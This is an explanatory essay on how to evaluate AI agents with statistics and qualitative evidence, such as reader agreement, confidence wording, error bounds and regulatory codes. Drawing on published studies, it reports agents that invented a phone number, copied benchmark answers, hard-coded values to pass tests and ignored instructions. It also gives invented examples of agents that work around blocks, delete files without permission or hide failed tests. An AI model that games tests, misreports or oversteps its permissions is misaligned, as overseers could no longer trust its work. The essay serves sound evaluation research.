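Bilson and colleagues compare seven such statistics. The choice matters because one that uses only the highest probability gives 0.60 for both runs and so cannot distinguish them. They recommend reporting the full list of probabilities when others will use the classification in further calculations, because one can almost never recover the list from a single statistic.

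The probabilities can be wrong too. In one case study, Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise forest, cropland, grassland and settlements in 2020 satellite images of part of Scotland. It misclassified 1.2% of other pixels from the same year and 5.7% of pixels from 2021. The error in its probabilities rose more steeply, from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting from how common each type of land is. A grader's error rates can likewise change from one version of an agent to the next.

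### How far two readers agree

People who classify transcripts don't usually produce probabilities, but evaluators can at least measure how often two readers agree. Suppose two analysts each read the 100 transcripts and flag 10 as containing a workaround.

| | Reader 2 flags it | Reader 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 flags it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader 1 does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

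The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts, but most of the transcripts contain nothing suspicious, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged transcripts at random. If each flagged a random 10%, they would both flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so we would expect them to agree on 82% by chance.

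Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the observed agreement *pₒ* with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The readers' agreement could have exceeded chance by at most 18 percentage points. It did so by 8, or 44% of the maximum, which gives a kappa of 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa is low despite the 90% agreement because both readers flagged only 5 of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

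The same 90% agreement can produce a much higher kappa. If each reader had flagged half the transcripts, and they had agreed on 45 flagged and 45 not flagged, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, because neither the percentage nor kappa shows how common the behaviour is. For ordered categories, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "low" and "high" more than one between "low" and "medium".

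Kappa also has sampling error. In this example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.73. The 100 transcripts are enough to show that the readers agreed more than they would by chance, but too few to show whether their agreement was poor or fairly good.

A low kappa usually means that the criteria are unclear, the cases are hard, or one reader is careless. The ten disputed transcripts may show which. If, for example, one reader counted retrying the same download as a workaround and the other didn't, the evaluators can clarify the criteria and have both read a fresh sample. They need to calculate kappa from the verdicts the readers gave before any discussion. A high kappa doesn't mean the readers are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

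### Confidence in words

Climate scientists and health researchers often have to report findings they can't express as a calculated interval. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave its authors a common vocabulary for this in a 2010 guidance note. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula links the ratings to the level of confidence, so the IPCC asks authors for a traceable account of how they reached it.

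Evidence and agreement need separate ratings because one can be strong while the other is weak. Five analysts who have read the same ten transcripts may agree completely, but ten transcripts are still limited evidence. According to the note, groups also tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, which is a good reason to collect each reader's verdict before any discussion.

When authors can estimate the probability of an outcome, from statistics or expert judgement, they use a separate likelihood scale.

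| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

According to the note, readers should not interpret confidence levels as probabilities. For example, evaluators could have high confidence that an agent is unlikely to try a workaround when blocked. "High confidence" would describe the strength of their evidence, while "unlikely" would mean a probability of at most 33%. An AI evaluation that uses words such as "likely" should print the percentages next to them, because these words have no fixed meaning in everyday speech.

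GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research) comes from health research, where reviewers combine interviews and observations from many studies, for example on why some parents refuse vaccines for their children. Its 2018 guidance defines confidence as the extent to which a finding reasonably represents the phenomenon of interest. Reviewers assess each finding separately, starting at high confidence and lowering it to moderate, low or very low if they have serious enough concerns about any of four components. The table adds concerns that might arise with the blocked agent.

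| Component | What reviewers consider | Possible concern about the blocked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | How well researchers designed and conducted the studies | The analysts knew which version they were reading |
| Coherence | How well the finding fits the data, including contrary cases | One workaround does not fit the pattern |
| Adequacy of data | How rich and plentiful the data are | The sample contains only nine workarounds |
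| Relevance | How closely the settings match the question | All the transcripts come from one harness |

The method is meant for findings drawn from several studies, so applying it to a single AI evaluation is an adaptation. Its main advantage over a bare "moderate confidence" is that critics can see which concern lowered the rating. With invented results, a finding about the blocked agent could read:

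> The evaluators asked whether the agent looks for a way around a block and whether it tries permitted routes first. They wrote the questions and criteria before reading any transcripts, then drew 100 of the 640 at random. Two analysts read all 100 separately. Both flagged the same 5 transcripts for workarounds, and each flagged 5 that the other did not (kappa 0.44). A third analyst upheld 4 of the 10 disputed cases. In 8 of the 9 confirmed cases, the agent tried a permitted route before the workaround. The analysts looked for exceptions and found one, in which the agent went straight to another website. The evaluators have moderate rather than high confidence that the agent usually tries permitted routes first, because they have only nine cases, all from one harness. Outside reviewers can inspect the transcripts, criteria and verdicts.

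A critic might argue for low confidence because the readers disagreed about most of the transcripts that either flagged, and the statement includes the figures needed to support that argument.

### An agent publishes an app

Some AI evaluations already use several of these parts. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) describes a type of test in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and evaluators judge the result largely by reading the logs. The criteria are loose enough that the paper counts an experiment in which Claude wrote a compiler in a sealed environment, because it was a single long task that people judged qualitatively.

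The paper also introduces CRUX, a project of 17 researchers who plan to run such tests regularly. For their first trial, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the forms, certificates and review process. The agent would succeed if the app was published, and needing fewer interventions counted as better performance. Two dry runs without Apple's review helped the researchers find faults in the set-up.

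The agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything within 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. About $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or faults in their own set-up. They count only one as avoidable, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The researchers noticed this only in a later round of reading the logs, and they acknowledge that they may have missed other errors.

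The trial shows that an agent can publish an app with a little help. It gives almost no information about how often an agent would succeed, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. For similar reasons, Kapoor and colleagues consider open-world evaluations unsuitable for comparing agents. Results may vary more from run to run than from one agent to another.

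Whether the agent needed one intervention or five depends on a judgement about who was responsible for each problem. The researchers had told the agent that some requests for help, such as with CAPTCHAs, were acceptable, but they don't report a complete rule or a second person's judgement. They describe the five interventions, so readers who disagree can recount.

### Researchers review an agent's answers to their own questions

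Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to judge work that no automatic grader could mark. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to review the result as if for a conference. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits and controlled, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables has become less accurate because the incoming data have changed.

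For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Both reviewers found some minor results interesting but clearly rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

Their written reasons are more informative than the scores. The agent working on the tabular model tried several signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

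- poor judgement about what makes research publishable;
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design;
- failure to abandon approaches that weren't working;
- poor use of the time and money available;
- a growing tendency to ignore instructions.

The study has several safeguards against hindsight and wishful thinking. Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. The team also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures. The paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a view that could have affected how they read the logs.

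The collaborators disagree about the cause of the failures. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The agents' behavior is therefore better established than its cause. The logs show, for example, that one agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

The reviews are open to more serious objections. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study. Each paper also got only one written review, and Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Clear rejections probably depend less on the choice of reviewer than borderline cases do, but the study didn't put any paper by human researchers through the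 same process. Kirgis and colleagues point out this gap for the AI reviewer that the agents consulted, which never recommended acceptance. Without a good paper to test it on, nobody can tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to the human reviewers.

### A language model reads the logs

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. They had GPT-5 inspect 2,184 transcripts, covering the specialised agents on four benchmarks. GPT-5 applied written rubrics for six topics: breaking instructions, failing to use tools properly, correcting mistakes, checking answers, running into obstacles in the environment, and taking shortcuts. The researchers chose the topics to suit the study's aims,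 but refined the exact questions as they went.

The inspection revealed behaviour that the scores did not show. Some agents found the benchmark's answers online, and others wrote plausible values into their code to pass the tests. In simulated airline bookings, agents charged the wrong credit card. The researchers also found real test questions from τ-bench in the worked examples supplied to one agent. A single confirmed case is enough to establish a problem like this, and they discarded that agent's results.

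The study also reports how often each behaviour occurred in the 1,634 transcripts that remained after τ-bench was excluded. Comparing failed runs with successful ones guards against hasty explanations. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 98% of failed runs contained a tool error, but so did 100% of successful runs, so the presence of a tool error alone does not explain the failures.

Even a large contrast can be misleading if the criteria produce it. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, GPT-5 identified an environmental obstacle in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. But the rubric applies only to runs that ended without a final answer, and those can hardly succeed, so the contrast follows largely from the definition. Another AssistantBench rubric, for breaking instructions, appears to describe an agent that supported its answer, but the example next to it shows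 one that did not. Outsiders can notice such problems only because Kapoor and colleagues published the rubrics.

To check GPT-5's verdicts, people read samples of the transcripts it had flagged under three of the rubrics.

| Benchmark and topic | Transcripts checked | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench, checking answers | 31 | 100% |
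| τ-bench, instructions | 36 | 94% |

(The paper's text names SciCode instead of τ-bench as the third benchmark.) These are good results, but they don't count the cases that GPT-5 missed. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and 90 of the flags are correct. If it misses nothing, 90 transcripts contain the behaviour, but if it misses half the cases, 180 do. Kapoor and colleagues explain that looking for missed cases is much harder because the transcripts are long and complex.

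On one AssistantBench rubric, GPT-5's verdicts agreed with Claude Sonnet 4's with a kappa of 0.82. This suggests that the rubric was clear enough for two models to apply consistently. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts were correct, since language models may make the same mistakes. GPT-5 also judged some of its own transcripts.

### What the three studies lack

The table compares the three studies with the seven parts of structured qualitative evidence.

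| Part | App trial | Reviews by the original authors | Log inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question fixed beforehand | Yes | Yes | Topics only |
| Rule for choosing cases | Reasons for choosing one task | Reasons for choosing two papers | Yes, within four benchmarks |
| Written criteria | For success, but not for reading the logs | For the reviews, but not for the five failures | Yes, refined during the work |
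| Independent judges | None reported for the logs | One written review per paper | A second language model, for one rubric |
| Search for contrary cases | Looked for errors in a successful run | Reported successes and tried a second model | Compared failed and successful runs |
| Open record | Logs | Reviews, survey and logs, with some material withheld for one paper | Logs and rubrics |
| Confidence with reasons | Limits described, but no level stated | Stated for each review, but not for each failure | Error checks for three rubrics, but no level stated |

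All three are much stronger than anecdotes, mainly because their records are open. Their main shortcoming is that none reports how often two people agreed when they classified the same cases separately. Checking this would have been easy in the app trial, where a second reader would have had only five interventions to judge. For the log inspection, two people could have read 100 randomly chosen transcripts, including some that GPT-5 had not flagged. Their verdicts would have shown how clear the rubrics were and roughly how much GPT-5 had missed.

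## When qualitative evidence can replace a number

Reviewers rejected both of Claude Opus 4.8's research papers, a success rate of zero out of two. At the 95% level, that result rules out only acceptance rates above 78%, so we learn little from it about how often such an agent would succeed. The reviewers' written reasons are more useful. They describe how the agent tried several signals and then declared that no signal could work, so a supervisor who reads them knows what to watch for.

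### The argument for descriptions

The case for letting a description stand in for a number rests on three premises:

1. A decision needs evidence that bears on the claim it depends on.
2. A number may bear on that claim weakly if it measures something else, or if nobody knows how far off it is.
3. A description may bear on the claim strongly if other people can check it.

If all three are true, a description is sometimes better evidence than a number. To make "bears on" precise, statisticians use the likelihood ratio:

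likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

Someone's odds on the claim after seeing the evidence should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the ratio to weigh test results, but it applies to descriptions too.

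For example, a company wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes files without permission. The agent's score of 87% on bug-repair tasks is nearly useless here, because careful and careless agents could easily get the same score. The likelihood ratio is about 1, however narrow the confidence interval. Analysts then search the agent's logs and document a case in which it deleted a folder even though it had been told to ask first. They estimate that they had a 60% chance of finding such a case if the agent does this, and a 2% chance of reporting one by mistake if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which turns even odds into odds of 30 to 1.

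The 60% and the 2% are judgements that a critic may dispute, but the critic can also read the log, which may resolve the disagreement.

A number is similarly weaker when its uncertainty is unknown. If a developer reports a four-point gain without stating the harness, the ratio might be large or close to 1.

A bad number doesn't make a description good evidence, since both may be worthless. Often the best response to a bad number is to measure the right thing, and evaluators who can do that should. Publishing a number and a description together is usually better than publishing either alone, so replacing the number altogether needs a stronger justification.

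### Four conditions

A description can replace a number if it meets all of these conditions:

- The claim concerns existence, kind or mechanism: whether something ever happens, what sort of thing it is, or how it comes about.
- No valid measure exists, or there are too few cases for a useful interval.
- The evaluators declare their procedure.
- The report says why there is no number.

One log can show that an agent deleted a folder without permission, that it did so to free up disk space, and that it had misread an instruction, but not how often this happens.

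The condition about measures keeps evaluators from replacing a good number with a more convenient story. Evaluators who say they had too few cases often mean that running more would have been too expensive. If an agent fails at all of five long research projects, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. With 60 failures in 60 projects, the limit would be about 5%. But each agent in the research study could spend $3,000 on model use, so 60 projects could cost $180,000. An evaluator may reasonably decide not to pay this, but should then give cost as the reason instead of claiming that the rate couldn't be measured.

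Declaring the procedure makes a description checkable, as the third premise requires. The reason for the missing number matters because evaluators might have measured something and disliked the result. An invented report that meets the four conditions might read:

> The evaluators asked whether the agent ever hides a failed test from its supervisor. A keyword search flagged 80 transcripts. Two analysts separately read all of them and found the same two cases, described below. Outside reviewers can read the 80 transcripts, the criteria and the verdicts. The evaluators give no rate because the search picked out unusual transcripts and they don't know how many cases it missed. Reading 1,000 random transcripts to estimate a rate would take about 330 hours, at 20 minutes each.

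Finding two transcripts out of 80 in which the agent hides failed tests supports the claim "the agent sometimes hides failed tests", but not "the agent hides failed tests in 2.5% of transcripts".

### Where a description cannot do the job

Words are a poor substitute for a rate because each one covers too wide a range. Most people would call a failure "rare" whether it happened once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100,000. If a company's agent handles a million tasks a month, the first rate means 1,000 failures a month and the second means 10.

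Small changes between versions are even harder to describe. An analyst who reads 100 transcripts from an agent that fails 17% of the time and 100 from one that fails 13% of the time will probably get the same impression of both. An analyst who knows which version is newer may also see an improvement because they expect one. A careful description can show that the new version fails differently, for instance by giving up early where the old one kept repeating the same command, but not that it fails four percentage points less often.

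Descriptions also can't show that a system meets a numerical threshold. If a hospital requires that fewer than 1% of an assistant's answers contain a dangerous error, someone has to estimate the error rate and its uncertainty. But a single example can be enough when the threshold is whether a system can do something at all. If a developer has promised extra security once a model can break into a particular simulated network without help, one genuine break-in is enough to show that the extra security is required.

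### Presence and absence

A single documented success shows that a system can do something, at least under the conditions of the test, provided the success is genuine. The system might have found the answer online, had help from a person, or guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question. When evaluators search many transcripts, even a small false-positive rate produces many false discoveries. Evaluators therefore need to check the case itself, and preferably reproduce it.

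Failing to find something is much weaker evidence that it never happens. If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. This approximation is called the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table lists several failure rates, with the number of failure-free trials Kaur calculates for each and the chance of no failures in 300 trials.

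| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that someone would notice every failure. Suppose the 300 trials were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the system always behaved the same way on the same task. The test would amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%. If the trials were independent but the readers missed half of all failures, the bound would be about 2%. The bound also applies only to the kind of trial in the test. A model that can detect tests may fail far more often in ordinary use.

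How strong a clean result or a single failure is as evidence depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur compares two possible rates, one half the other, in a test of 520 trials. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is good evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

A single failure proves that a system can fail, but it can also be evidence that failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, evaluators would expect about five failures in 520 trials. Seeing just one is about seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. Whether the result is good or bad news therefore depends on whether people wanted to know if the system ever fails or how often it does.

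A description of a system can sometimes show that it can't do something when trials can't show this. If an agent runs on a computer with no network connection, a competent inspection of that computer is better evidence that the agent can't send email than any number of trials in which it didn't, because the inspection checks for the connection that sending email requires. Inspectors can overlook a connection, so the report has to state what they checked.

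### What the EU Code permits

Three well-known sets of rules allow some judgement, but none lets evaluators omit the uncertainty just because it is hard to calculate.

The European Commission released its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and others led the working groups behind the Code's safety and security chapter. The chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" to society.

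Developers who sign the Code can state a risk without a percentage. They have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but their estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact.

The evidence behind the estimate still has to meet a high standard. Model evaluations need internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (relevance to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Suggested ways to show internal validity include close inspection of transcripts as well as adequate sample sizes and statistical power. Where people label the data, they also include blinding or reports of agreement between labellers. Evaluations also have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, where a fixed score would be of little use.

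In their reports to the European AI Office, signatories describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how its scores compare across versions and settings. They also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples give an outsider an idea of what the test looks like, but they are weak evidence that the outputs are free of a given problem. If 10% of the outputs have the problem, there is a 59% chance that none of the five random samples will show it.

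The Code is stricter about thresholds. For the four risks it names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), developers have to define levels of risk in terms of the model's capabilities. These levels have to be "measurable", a word the Code doesn't define. A level such as "has completed this task at least once" might qualify, and one successful attempt would show that a model had reached it. Developers would need a rate for a level such as "succeeds in more than half of attempts".

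Developers also need numbers to show that a new model is as safe as an earlier one, which can exempt the new model from outside evaluation. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". On a test of 100 questions, the margin of error can easily exceed five points even in a paired comparison, so a small benchmark is poor evidence that a model meets this requirement. Signatories must allow for measurement errors with a wide enough safety margin.

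### What NIST and ISO/IEC 17025 permit

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations more freedom by letting them choose which parts to apply. Under one provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure*, they should start by measuring the most significant risks and properly document any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

The provision covers organisations that lack a method for measuring a risk and those that may have one but won't use it because they consider it too expensive. It accepts either reason if the organisation documents it, but readers should ask which one applies. Meeting the provision doesn't make a description of an unmeasured risk good evidence that the risk is low.

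ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. According to *7.6 Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty*, an online restatement of one of its clauses, a laboratory must evaluate the uncertainty of its tests. If the test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from the theory behind the method and practical experience with it, which resembles a Type B evaluation.

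ILAC (2021), the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories, suggests that for qualitative tests the probabilities of false positives and false negatives may be more relevant than an interval. Evaluators who classify transcripts could likewise report how often their readers miss a behaviour or see one that isn't there. If a laboratory can't reasonably evaluate some component of the uncertainty, accreditation bodies may encourage it to say so in the test report.

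ILAC also says that a pass or fail result based on a measured quantity still has measurement uncertainty. If an AI developer measures a violation rate of 0.8% against a limit of 1% and reports only "passed", the result is still uncertain, but readers can't see the number behind it. With 8 violations in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, so the true rate could well be above the limit.

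### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that produced both numbers and descriptions. The trial tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do work that could also be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

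The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no language models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect. Given five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed about 13, or roughly two and a half times the rate, for a significant result.

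Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. With it, they estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind (95% Bayesian interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

The 1.42 refers to one hypothetical task and the 0.79 to the whole sequence, so a headline saying that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to make a virus" would be wrong.

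A description could not replace the 1.42, because the claim is about the size of an effect and so fails the condition on claims. The paper's phrase "modest performance benefit" is a fair summary, but only the interval shows that the results are compatible with a success rate about a quarter lower or more than two and a half times as high. The interval is wide, but it still makes a fivefold benefit on a typical task look very unlikely.

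The trial also shows a limit to what one documented success can prove. Four novices with a language model completed the core tasks, and any one of them is enough to show that such a person can do it. But even all four together are very weak evidence that the model made the difference, because five people completed the tasks without one. A claim about what a system adds needs a comparison, which a description of successful users can't supply.

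Descriptions are much more useful for explaining where the models stopped helping. According to the participants' transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did worse at molecular cloning, where they often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Counts elsewhere in the trial fit this account. People with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but their requests were correct about as often. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059).

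Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent: anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. This finding adds information that the completion rates miss, and counting steps made it stronger evidence than a general impression of "more progress" would have been.

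We need the numbers to establish how much the models helped in this trial, but the transcripts can be enough to explain why the models didn't help more. Neither provides much evidence about later models, which may not make the same mistakes.

### Anthropic's judgements about its own research

How much AI systems speed up AI research is harder to measure, because research projects differ so much and anyone who repeats a project has already learned from the first attempt. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development nevertheless reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

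The 26% depends on thousands of possible judgements about what "leading" means, so it is only as reliable as the definition and the raters. Anthropic's models may favour work by similar models, or accept an agent's account of its own contribution without checking it. Comparing their ratings with people's verdicts on a random sample could reveal either problem.

If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work all along, the February figure could not have been below 1%, so constant leniency of that kind can't explain the rise. But the raters may have become more lenient, perhaps because the company used a newer model or because Claude's role is described more confidently in recent logs. To test this, the same raters could classify a mixture of February and August projects with the dates removed, and people could check a sample from each month.

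A description could replace the 26% for some claims but not others. One well-documented project would support "Claude can lead a research project under supervision" better than the index does, because the claim is only that this is possible. "Claude leads a quarter of the work" needs a number because it states a rate.

Neither claim is about acceleration. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 60% of the original time. The project is then about 1.7 times as fast, although the programmers may truthfully report a fivefold gain in coding speed.

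A developer could also ask its staff for their opinion. Suppose it asks 20 researchers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. The rule for zero successes gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of similar researchers who would say yes, not on the probability that the model could do the job. All 20 might be wrong for the same reason, such as never having given the model a whole project.

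The biology trial gives some reason for caution about such opinions. All participants worked on the same tasks, but during the study those without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that the models had helped.

A survey is more useful if its questions are about things staff have seen. Researchers can say which tasks they no longer do themselves, where they had to correct the model, and what it did when an experiment failed. With a fixed question, a stated rule for choosing respondents, and examples that others can check, their answers could be enough to support a claim about the kinds of work the model can do. They could not replace an estimate of how much faster the research has become. To estimate that, the developer could randomly assign comparable tasks to be done with or without the model and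 record how long each one takes.

### Convenient conclusions and vague words

Critics may object that judgement makes it too easy to reach a convenient conclusion. A developer that wants to release a model can describe alarming behaviour as "isolated" and encouraging behaviour as "consistent", or decide that no valid measure exists when the available one gives an unfavourable result.

A developer can also get the number it wants by choosing the harness, token budget or benchmark, but that is a weak defence of descriptions, because they take much longer to check. Readers can redo a calculation in minutes, while checking a conclusion drawn from 100 transcripts, at 20 minutes each, takes about 33 hours. If nobody has that time, the conclusion goes unchecked even when the transcripts are available.

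Evaluators can limit their own freedom by fixing the question and criteria in advance, having outsiders choose the transcripts, and paying someone to argue the opposite case. The Code similarly requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a model's safety would no longer hold.

Qualitative evidence can replace a number only if the developer doesn't get the benefit of the doubt about what is missing. An unmeasured failure rate could be high, so anyone who relies on a description to show that a system is safe should need a wider safety margin than someone with a good measurement. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive not to measure.

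The other objection is that words can be vague. Two experts may both sign a report that calls a risk "unlikely" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 25%, and the decision-maker never learns that they disagree. The Code's example of a qualitative matrix lists a probability only as "unlikely", so it has this problem unless the developer defines the term.

A single number can hide disagreement between experts. For example, two experts' estimates might average 13%, a figure neither of them believes. The remedy is to publish their separate judgements and the reasons for them. If the experts disagree because one has seen a log that the other hasn't, sharing it can resolve the disagreement. If they have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the report should say so.

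Experts who can say that their words mean 1% or 25% already have a number, and they should print it when they make a claim about probability. Words alone are safest when there is no underlying percentage to report, as when two analysts disagree about whether an agent misread an instruction or ignored it. Readers can then check both accounts against the transcript.
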